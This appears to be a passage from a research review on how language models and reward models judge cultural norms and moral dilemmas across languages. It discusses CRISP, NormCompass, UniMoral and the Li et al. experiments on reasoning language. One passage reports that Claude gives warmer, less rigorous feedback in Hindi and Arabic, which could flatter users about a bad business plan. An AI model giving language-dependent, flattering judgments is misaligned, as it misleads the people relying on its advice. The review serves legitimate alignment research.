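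Zhang and colleagues developed Think-as-Locals to make judges less dependent on surface cues. The judge first writes a list of weighted criteria for the question, then compares two answers. During reinforcement learning, it receives +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 for choosing the wrong one. It also receives a bonus if its criteria and reasoning make the right verdict more probable than it would have been without them.

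The researchers tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. The table also includes RM-R1, a rival method for training judges to reason, which they retrained on the same data:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Think-as-Locals with Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Think-as-Locals with Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| Think-as-Locals with Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 49.9% |
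| Think-as-Locals with Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 46.6% |
| RM-R1 with a 7B Qwen model | 54.6% | 75.5% |

The first of these judges has only 7 billion parameters, yet it beat the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0% on the same three languages. But RM-R1 gained 20.9 points from the same training data and finished only 3.3 points behind the first judge, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data rather than the method.

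The training data also gave both judges an advantage on CARB. Of about 34,700 training pairs, 15,459 were left over from the construction of CARB, and 11,865 came from CARE, the native ratings of answers in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. A judge trained on CARB's leftovers can learn to recognise answers written from a text about the wrong country. On M-RewardBench, which was built differently, Think-as-Locals raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 3.3 points, compared with 16.2 on CARB.

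The criteria can be generic. In one example, answer A says that Chinese guests usually arrive on time when invited to someone's home, and answer B says that they usually come a little late. The untrained model chose B, which is wrong according to CARB. The trained model weighted accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%, criteria that would also suit a question about chemistry, and then judged A accurate. Training changed which statement the model treated as true, but the criteria don't explain why.

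Still, when Zhang and colleagues repeated their four edits, the trained judge reacted more to changes in content and less to surface features than before. This is an improvement, but the answers again stated the custom explicitly.

### Scenarios that leave the norm out

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, wanted a reward model for situations where the relevant custom is not stated. In one of their scenarios, a person receives a present at their workplace farewell in Germany, and the question is what to do with it. One reply recommends opening it in front of the group, and another recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. Both are friendly and well written. The first is appropriate according to the norm behind the scenario, which is that Germans open a present when they receive it, but neither the scenario nor the question mentions this norm.

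The researchers began with 1,636 norms from three existing datasets. About half came from quiz questions on everyday culture (CulturalBench) or food (FORK), which a DeepSeek model turned into one-sentence rules. The rest came from NormAd, which already states its norms as rules. After removing duplicates they had 1,629, and they used GPT-5.5 to turn these into scenarios:

1. The model invents up to three settings for each norm, with a time, a place and a relationship between the people involved.
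2. For each setting it writes a scenario and a practical question. The scenario contains clues that make the norm relevant but doesn't state it.
3. Another copy of the model, which hasn't seen the norm, answers the question and says which norms it thinks apply.
4. A further copy, which has the norm in front of it, checks whether the recommended action fits, whether the clues support it and whether the text gives the rule away.
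5. If the scenario fails, the model revises it and tries again, for up to five rounds of checking. After that the researchers discard it.

The process produced 4,430 scenarios from 19 cultures. A scenario was kept only if GPT-5.5 could work out the norm from the clues, so the data contains no scenarios whose norm this model would miss. Only ten of the 1,629 norms were left without a usable scenario, so the filter did not exclude many of the subtler ones. GPT-5.5 apparently recognised nearly all the norms once it had enough clues, which suggests that they are fairly well documented.

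Many of the norms concern etiquette, such as how to eat, tip or give presents. Etiquette can still be relevant to morality, since many Chinese students called littering and loud talking *bu daode* (immoral). But a reward model that does well on questions about presents may still do badly on questions about what someone owes a widowed father.

To get comparisons, the researchers had ten language models answer every scenario and added answers they had deliberately generated to be better or worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, was given the norm and scored each answer from 1 (clearly the wrong action) to 5 (fully appropriate). When two answers to a scenario had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. The researchers dropped ties and kept at most eight pairs per scenario.

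Two small reward models were trained on these pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry formula. CRISP-RM's input includes the name of the culture, the scenario, the question and the answer, but not the norm. The German example records only that opening the present now was preferred to opening it later, so the model has to infer the norm during training.

The test set, NormCompass, contains 222 scenarios based on norms that don't appear in the training data, so CRISP-RM can't do well on it just by memorising rules. Its training data may include norms similar to some of these, since the three source datasets overlap. More likely, the Qwen3 models it is built on had already learned many of these customs from ordinary text, and training on the comparisons taught them to use the customs in scoring.

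### Choosing among 16 answers

Yuan and colleagues first used the reward models to select answers. Six language models each wrote 16 answers to every scenario, and a reward model picked one from each set. GPT-5.6 Sol, again shown the norm, then scored the selected answers.

They repeated this on a second test, *CultureForest* (2026), which some of the same researchers built. It links each question to three norms from the Cultural Atlas. For each norm, a small model trained for this task classifies the answer as satisfying it (+1), violating it (−1) or not addressing it (−0.5). Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much, and the result is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

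| How the answer was chosen | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| Skywork V2, 4 billion parameters | 3.71 | 55.37 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 3.83 | 55.44 |
| CRISP-RM, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP-RM, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.23 |

INF-ORM was the best general reward model on NormCompass. It improved on random choice by 0.23 points, so it must reward a good part of what the norms require, or something that usually goes along with it. The larger CRISP-RM improved on random choice by 0.32 points. Its lead of 0.09 is small, especially since the 222 scenarios come from only 78 norms. CRISP-RM did better than INF-ORM on answers from five of the six language models and slightly worse on Gemma's.

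On CultureForest, all seven general reward models tested did slightly worse than random choice. This result is stronger evidence for CRISP-RM because a different model does the scoring and the questions come from another source.

Yuan and colleagues also examined what the general reward models miss by comparing, for 71 scenarios, an appropriate answer with two others of similar length and tone. The generic answer left out or blurred the decisive action, and the opposite answer recommended the wrong action with a plausible excuse. General reward models could often distinguish the appropriate answer from the generic one, but much less reliably from the opposite one. In the German case, they gave a higher score to opening the present later. One would expect this pattern from a reward model that scores definite, courteous advice highly with little regard for whether it is right for Germany.

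*CultureForest* offers another reason to be careful with tests such as CARB, which ask for the best of four answers. GPT-5.2 picked the right option on 92% of its multiple-choice questions, but when it had to judge each of the four options separately, it got all four right on only 53%. This gap overstates the difference, because a model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only about 52% of the time. Even so, a model with 85% accuracy would accept a fair number of inappropriate options when judging them separately. *CultureForest* concludes that models often know a norm but fail to apply it.

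### Tuning a language model on the scores

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than selecting from 16 answers, because it can produce answers that the language model would not otherwise have written. The researchers tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with several rewards. One was Skywork V2, a general reward model. Another, which they call CuSiR, combined scores for culture, social behaviour and politeness from a Llama model that was given the norm when scoring culture. In the last row, a second trained model, also given the norm, adds a reward if the answer's explanation relies on the right norm.

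| Reward | Qwen3-4B, NormCompass | Qwen3-4B, CultureForest | Qwen3-8B, NormCompass | Qwen3-8B, CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 3.27 | 56.18 | 3.71 | 60.07 |
| Skywork V2 | 3.52 | 23.96 | 3.60 | 29.39 |
| CuSiR | 3.08 | 24.52 | 3.59 | 26.13 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.69 | 57.60 | 3.95 | 60.08 |
| CRISP-RM and explanation reward | 3.86 | 60.28 | 4.01 | 58.75 |

Tuning Qwen3-4B with CRISP-RM as the reward raised its NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.69. A little of that gain comes from formatting, because answers in an invalid format score zero and tuning made such answers rarer. Counting only valid answers, the gain is 0.37 instead of 0.42.

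The gain is much smaller when GPT-5.6 Sol isn't the judge. That model both labelled the training pairs and scores NormCompass, so tuning a language model on CRISP-RM trains it to give answers that GPT-5.6 Sol rates highly. On CultureForest, CRISP-RM added 1.4 points to Qwen3-4B's score and nothing to Qwen3-8B's. But a third, weaker model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gained 11.9 points there, or 9.2 counting only valid answers.

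The most striking result is the fall in Qwen3-4B's score from 56.18 to 23.96 when it was tuned on Skywork V2. If the model's answers never violated a norm, that would mean going from satisfying about 71% of the norms to about 49%. The fall is just as large among valid answers, so formatting doesn't explain it. Letting the same reward model select from 16 answers lowered the score by only 1.6 points, so most of the loss appeared only when training could push the language model towards new kinds of answer.

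Two results in the table make it doubtful that Skywork V2 fails to recognise cultural norms and trained them out of the model. The same tuned model improved on NormCompass, from 3.27 to 3.52, and CuSiR, whose judge was given the written norm, caused almost the same collapse on CultureForest. A change in the style of the answers could account for both results. NormCompass requires one decisive action, while CultureForest checks for three norms and deducts points if an answer omits any of them. A model that learned to give focused advice on one issue, or to stay general and polite, would lose many points on CultureForest. Counting how many answers were neutral and how many violated a norm would show whether this happened.

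Yuan and colleagues also examined where the tuning helped by sorting the scenarios according to whether the untuned model's explanation had identified the norm. After tuning with CRISP-RM, the average score rose from 2.29 to 3.17 where the untuned model had missed the norm altogether, and fell from 4.77 to 4.44 where it had stated the norm clearly. Tuning seems to make models consider customs they would have overlooked, but also to make answers that were already good somewhat worse. However, the sorting used only one answer per scenario, and answers vary. Even without tuning, an answer that happened to be poor would tend to be followed by a better one, and an unusually good answer by a worse one. Asking the untuned model a second time would show how much of the change is due to this variation.

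### Who supplied the norms

CRISP-RM is good evidence that comparisons can carry a norm that neither the scenario nor the record states. The norm came from a written sentence given to an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose instructions treat that sentence as the standard. Two people also scored 100 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But they had been given the norm too, so their scores show that people and the AI apply a written rule in much the same way, not whether Germans would choose the same answer.

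The instructions also discourage a sensible kind of caution. Advice to check local customs or other people's preferences doesn't count as a solution unless it leads to a suitable action, and an answer that leaves the decisive issue open can score at most 3. So a reply that suggests asking the colleagues whether they would like to see the present opened could lose to one that applies the rule, even though some Germans would rather open a present at home. Yuan and colleagues warn that the norms simplify varied practices, and they advise against using the reward model to predict how an individual will behave.

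CRISP-RM's input also named the culture to consider. Chatbot users rarely specify one, and the language of a message is a poor substitute. Even naming a group is not always enough. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the scores of seven reward models into distributions over survey answers and compared these with the answers of 60 American social groups. The models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with people from the South with less formal education matched most closely, and instructions to take a particular group's perspective did not remove the bias. Those models had not been trained on comparisons labelled by group, whereas CRISP-RM's training pairs named the culture, which may be why it learned to use the name.

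Annotators of ordinary preference data see no written rule, and the record usually omits their country. CRISP avoids both problems by writing the norm down first and attaching a country to it, but this leaves out any intuition that nobody has yet put into words.

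## The same moral dilemma put to models in different languages

Researchers can also study a community's moral judgments without writing down its norms. They ask people what they would do in a dilemma, put the same dilemma to a model in their language, and compare the choices. Farid, Lin and colleagues did this in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025). The 2026 revision covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

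### Agreement with speakers of six languages

The human choices come from UniMoral, a dataset Kumar and Jurgens (2025) introduced in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* They took 16 dilemmas from psychological tests of moral reasoning and had a Llama model write variations that added factors such as the law, emotions or relationships. They also had Llama rewrite dilemmas from Reddit. Three speakers of each language said which of two actions they would choose in each dilemma, and the majority choice counts as the right answer for that language.

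Farid and colleagues tested the models on 194 of these dilemmas. They measured agreement with weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1. UniMoral's annotators split almost evenly between the two actions, so the score is close to the share of dilemmas on which the model and the majority agree, and guessing would earn about 0.5. The table shows the average for all 13 models and the scores of four of them:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
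|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Kumar and Jurgens prepared the dilemmas in English, translated them by machine into the other five languages and checked the results by hand, so only the choices are native to each language. Farid and colleagues describe the dilemmas as native too, and argue that translation therefore can't explain the gaps. This error may matter less than it seems, because the annotators read the same translations as the models, and a mistranslation that changed the story would have changed it for both.

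### Weak language ability or different values

Different values don't explain the Hindi average well. Two Llama models matched Hindi speakers' choices about as well as they matched English speakers', so the Hindi choices can't be very unusual. The other 11 models all scored 0.35 or less. To score 0.13 through disagreement alone, a model would have to pick the opposite action in nearly nine out of ten dilemmas.

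Unusable answers are a more likely explanation. The models had to give their reasoning and a numerical verdict in a strict data format, and one Hindi reply that Farid and colleagues published contained no readable verdict. They don't report how often this happened. If such replies count as errors, a model that gave a readable verdict on only one dilemma in ten, and agreed with the majority on 75% of those, would score about 0.14. Three other models scored 0.34 or 0.35 in Hindi, close to the 0.33 a model would get by always choosing the same action.

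Scores on other tests also suggest a problem with the answers. On the Hindi translation of ETHICS, Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.93 on questions about justice and 0.13 on questions about duty. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.93 on short commonsense judgments in Hindi but 0.13 on UniMoral. A model that can read Hindi well enough for one of these tests can presumably read it well enough for the other. Each test had its own prompt in each language, so one confusing prompt could lower one score without affecting the others.

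Some errors look like weak comprehension. In one ETHICS item, the speaker no longer exercises with a trainer because the trainer overworked herself and is taking a break. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it rejected the excuse because the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason to stop, so the Arabic verdict contradicts its own reasoning rather than expressing a different view about what people owe their trainers.

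Differences in values could explain more of the smaller gaps. Between any two of English, Spanish and Russian, the models' choices on UniMoral differed on only 9–13% of the dilemmas. If English and Russian speakers had made the same choices, the models' average scores in the two languages should differ by at most about 13 points, but they differ by 18. Either Russian speakers chose differently from English speakers on some dilemmas, or unreadable answers lowered the Russian score.

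The majority vote of three annotators is also an unreliable standard. If 70% of a community would choose one action, a majority of three would pick it only about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a model that always chose the community's preferred action would match the label only that often. If Russian speakers were more divided than English speakers, such a model would match their labels less often.

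UniMoral could support a more direct test, because speakers of all six languages judged the same dilemmas. Researchers could compare a model's answers in Arabic with the choices of both Arabic and English speakers. If the answers matched the English speakers' choices more closely, that would suggest that the model applies English speakers' values in Arabic. A poor match with both groups would suggest that it can't do the task in Arabic.

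The Chinese part of the study is inconclusive. Farid and colleagues used CMoralEval, a test written and labelled in Chinese, and translated it into the other five languages. The models' published scores for matching the Chinese labels average 0.46 in Chinese, 0.51 in Russian and 0.52 in English, all close to what guessing would earn. Even Qwen3.5 27B, from a Chinese developer, scored only 0.50 in Chinese. The researchers had turned multiple-choice questions into judgments of single actions, and an action that is clearly the worse of two may be hard to judge alone.

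### The reasons models gave

Farid and colleagues also studied the explanations given by Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best overall average. They had Llama 3.3 70B score how much each of ten ethical theories influenced each explanation. Utilitarian reasoning, which is based on consequences, had the most influence in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, with 38–56% of the total weight. In Hindi, reasoning from duties and rules had the most, with 38%. An expert who scored 40 of the English and Hindi explanations mostly agreed with Llama.

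The prompts probably explain part of this pattern. ETHICS has separate tests for utilitarianism, duty, justice and virtue, and the prompts specified which approach to use. The Hindi prompt for the utilitarianism test, for example, begins by describing the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. A model that follows such instructions will give utilitarian reasons in any language. Results for UniMoral alone would be more informative, since its dilemmas don't belong to one theory.

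The researchers then looked for signs of local values. In one analysis, they used a dictionary that links words to the concerns of moral foundations theory to test which kinds of words in a scenario went with a verdict that the action was permissible. In English, Chinese and Russian alike, words about care and fairness went with permissible verdicts, while words about loyalty, authority and purity went with impermissible ones. Models that followed local values would probably vary more between languages, but the researchers had machine-translated the dictionary word by word, which is risky for moral vocabulary.

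In a second analysis, the UniMoral annotators' own moral values rarely predicted the models' choices. Only four of the 30 combinations of value and language showed a reliable link, when one or two would be expected by chance, and concern for care had no reliable effect in any language. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't adapt to local values.

But the test would almost certainly have given this result anyway. Each annotator judged only seven dilemmas, and the models never saw the annotators' values. Suppose three unusually caring people happened to judge a dilemma about a lost wallet. Their questionnaire answers would not affect a model's choice on that dilemma, even if the model shared the values of their whole community. The comparison would work only if people with particular values tended to receive particular dilemmas.

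### Separating the story from the reasoning

When a model reaches different verdicts on the same dilemma in two languages, the cause could be the language of the story or the language in which the model reasons. Li and colleagues illustrate this in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* with a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test first. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

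An ordinary comparison changes both languages at once. Li and colleagues added the two mixed conditions, an English story with Chinese reasoning and a Chinese story with English reasoning. In this example, the verdict depended only on the language of reasoning:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | Against the parents | For the parents |
| Story in Chinese | Against the parents | For the parents |

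Researchers tested nine models on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 they adapted from CMoralEval. They presented each story in English and in Chinese, told the models to reason in one language or the other, and recorded how often each model said the narrator had acted wrongly. On the Reddit dilemmas, the Chinese model Ernie said so for 54.9% of English stories when told to reason in English and 33.7% when told to reason in Chinese, a drop of 21.2 points. For Chinese stories, the drop was 26.5 points. The average of the two, 23.9 points, is the effect of reasoning language. Changing the story's language while keeping the same instruction moved Ernie's figures by only 2.5 and 2.8 points.

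The figures given earlier with Jinnai's experiment, 7.2 points for the language of the reasoning and 3.5 for the language of the story, are average effects across the nine models on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3. The paper's model-by-model results give different averages, 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though the language of the reasoning has the larger effect in both sets.

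These figures describe the overall share of harsh verdicts, so a verdict that becomes harsher cancels out one that becomes more lenient. Counting every reversed verdict gives a different result. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing only the reasoning language reversed 17.8% of verdicts on average, and changing only the story language reversed 18.3%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 13.1% and 16.1%. Reasoning in Chinese tends to make verdicts more lenient, whereas changing the story's language makes some harsher and others more lenient. For someone asking a single question, the story's language may matter as much as the reasoning language.

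Some of these reversals may have little to do with language. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often simply rewording a story in English changes the verdict. They also told the translating models to adapt the stories where appropriate, which sometimes changed the setting. In one story, YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a text message became a WeChat message. But when they repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models, the effects were similar, at 7.8 points for reasoning and 3.4 for the story.

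Li and colleagues estimated how strongly concerns such as care, loyalty and purity predicted the verdicts of each of the nine models. The ranking of these concerns was much the same in every condition (an average correlation of 0.88). The researchers conclude that the models apply similar priorities in Chinese but judge less harshly.

### Language or role

The instruction to reason in Chinese began, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This sets a persona as well as a language, so a model could respond with the opinions it associates with a Chinese person, and the language itself might make no difference.

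Li and colleagues tried to control for this with 30 stories and three models. They replaced the role with the instruction "Answer in Chinese, but do not change your moral standards", and told the model to apply the principles it would use in English. The table shows how many verdicts differed from those given under the ordinary English prompt:

| Model | With the Chinese role | Told to keep its English standards |
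|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% |

They interpret the remaining differences as a sign that the role isn't the whole explanation, which may be right, but the evidence is slight. The percentages correspond to a drop from three stories to two out of 26 for Claude, and from eight to seven out of 28 for Qwen, so the control changed one verdict for each model. The control also both removed the role and added a request to keep English standards. Asking for reasoning in Chinese with no role would be a cleaner test, as would giving a model the Chinese role and having it reason in English.

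Ernie's results provide some evidence that the instruction to reason in a particular language affects judgments even when the reasoning language stays the same. When told to reason in English about the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie always reasoned in Chinese. It judged the narrator to be wrong 43.6% of the time under that instruction, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Since its reasoning was in Chinese in both cases, something else about the instruction, perhaps the role, must have caused most of the 12-point difference. Among the six models that followed the language instruction more than 90% of the time, the effect of reasoning language was 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 for story language.

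The models' reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as their reasoning in English, measured in characters. Some of the difference arises because Chinese uses fewer characters to say the same thing. But lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, so the models may have been more lenient in Chinese partly because they considered fewer objections.

### Claude in twenty languages

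Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines how Claude behaves in ordinary use, where few people ask for a one-word moral verdict. The study sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice about a job or feedback on their work. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The conversations took place during two weeks in May 2026 (Tran, 2026, *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, The Week).

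Claude itself labelled each conversation, marking which of 339 values its answers had expressed. The researchers then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to appear together. Claude's answers differed most between languages on the scale that runs from warmth, which includes encouragement and positive framing, to rigour, which includes accuracy and challenging assumptions. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. They were also most accommodating in Arabic and most cautious in English.

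Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. The person who asks in Hindi may get a warmer answer and come away with a better impression of the plan. If the plan is bad, the warmer answer could cost that person money.

The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but this can't remove every difference between people who write to Claude in Hindi and those who write in Russian. Nobody put identical questions to Claude in all 20 languages. The labels may also be biased. A model that learned to recognise warmth mainly from English could mislabel routine polite formulas in Arabic as unusual warmth. And the four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed.

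The study is still useful evidence that language differences are not confined to small open models or artificial tests. It is weaker evidence about moral judgment, because a warm answer and a rigorous one can give the same advice, such as to apologise to a friend. Anthropic also doesn't know what causes the differences or how much variation is desirable, and it didn't ask users in any language which kind of answer they preferred.

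### Consistency and local fit

A developer who learns that a model's verdicts change with the language might want to make them the same in every language, or to match them to what speakers of each language think. These aims conflict wherever the speakers disagree. Suppose speakers of two languages disagree about 10 of 100 dilemmas. A model that fits both groups perfectly must change its verdict on exactly those 10, while a perfectly consistent model must go against one group or the other on each of them. A model that instead changes its verdict on 10 other dilemmas is as inconsistent as the first and fits neither group.

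The number of reversed verdicts therefore can't show whether a model is adapting well. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't. When both the story and the reasoning were in English, their 13 models judged the narrator wrong in about 33% of the Chinese dilemmas. When both were in Chinese, they did so in 29%, further from the 50% in the Chinese answer key. This comparison is crude, because two sets of verdicts can have the same share of "wrong" verdicts and still disagree about every case, but it gives no sign that switching to Chinese brought the models closer to Chinese judgment.

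One argument for consistency is that someone who speaks two languages can get opposite advice about the same facts without knowing it, since most people will never ask in both. Developers also test models mostly in English, and those tests do little to protect an Arabic speaker if the model behaves differently in Arabic. Li and colleagues add that people could exploit the differences by switching to whichever language gets the answer they want.

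A change of language is also a poor reason for a model to change its verdict. In one of the Reddit stories, a woman has taken in her sister and brother-in-law, who lost their home to their child's medical debts. She asks the couple to stop showering together. When everything was in English, the model answered that she was wrong to burden guests under such stress. When everything was in Chinese, it answered that she was entitled to set rules in her own home. It also mentioned the awkwardness that shared bathing can cause in Chinese families, although nothing in the original story suggests that this family is Chinese.

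A model that gives consistent answers across languages is still applying somebody's standard, and most of the training text and testing is in English. If it tells everyone that adult children may put their careers first, it treats all its users alike but favours those who already agreed. The same act can also mean different things in different places. Declining to house a widowed father may be an ordinary decision where pensions and care homes are common, and close to abandonment where they aren't. Good advice has to take this into account. Tone may need to vary too, since frank criticism that seems helpful in Russian might seem insulting in Hindi. People also sometimes judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language, so a perfectly consistent model would be more consistent than many of its bilingual users.

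Advice that matches the local majority's view can be unfair to the person asking. A model that matched majority opinion everywhere would tell some women to stay with violent husbands. The judgments of three annotators per dilemma are an even weaker basis for advice.

Consistency across languages and sensitivity to local expectations conflict less if a model responds to what it knows about a person's situation instead of the language of the message. It could then give a woman in Chengdu who describes her family the same answer in English and Chinese, and give a different answer to a woman in Ohio whose circumstances differ. A developer could test this by changing the stated location and the language separately. The model would still need a standard for deciding which local expectations to respect and which to question, and consistency across languages wouldn't provide one.

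### Where the differences could come from

All these studies tested finished models, so they can't show that preference data caused the differences. The differences could also come from the initial training text, which varies between languages in amount and kind, or from the example answers and written principles used in training. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular people write a model's constitution, so the model may reflect their cultural perspective too.

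Farid and colleagues tried to trace the source by searching the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for phrases from the model's answers. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the initial training text and 2.8% from the example answers and preference data used later. The later stages accounted for a larger share of the matches in other languages, especially Russian. However, the initial text is so much larger that most matches would come from it anyway, and a shared phrase doesn't show that a document influenced a verdict. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched the training documents.

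Examining models' internal activity gives better evidence that moral distinctions exist before preference tuning. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each moral concern, such as care, they averaged a model's internal activity on scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction that represents the concern. They then checked whether posts that people had labelled with the same concern scored higher along that direction.

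The base models already distinguished moral concerns in roughly the way people do. Adding the direction for one of these concerns to a model's activations while it answered changed its moral judgments in predictable ways, which suggests that the directions influence those judgments. Tuning changed some parts of this structure and left others largely intact. A difference between a model's English and Hindi judgments could therefore have arisen before the model was trained on any preference data, and tuning could have widened or narrowed it.
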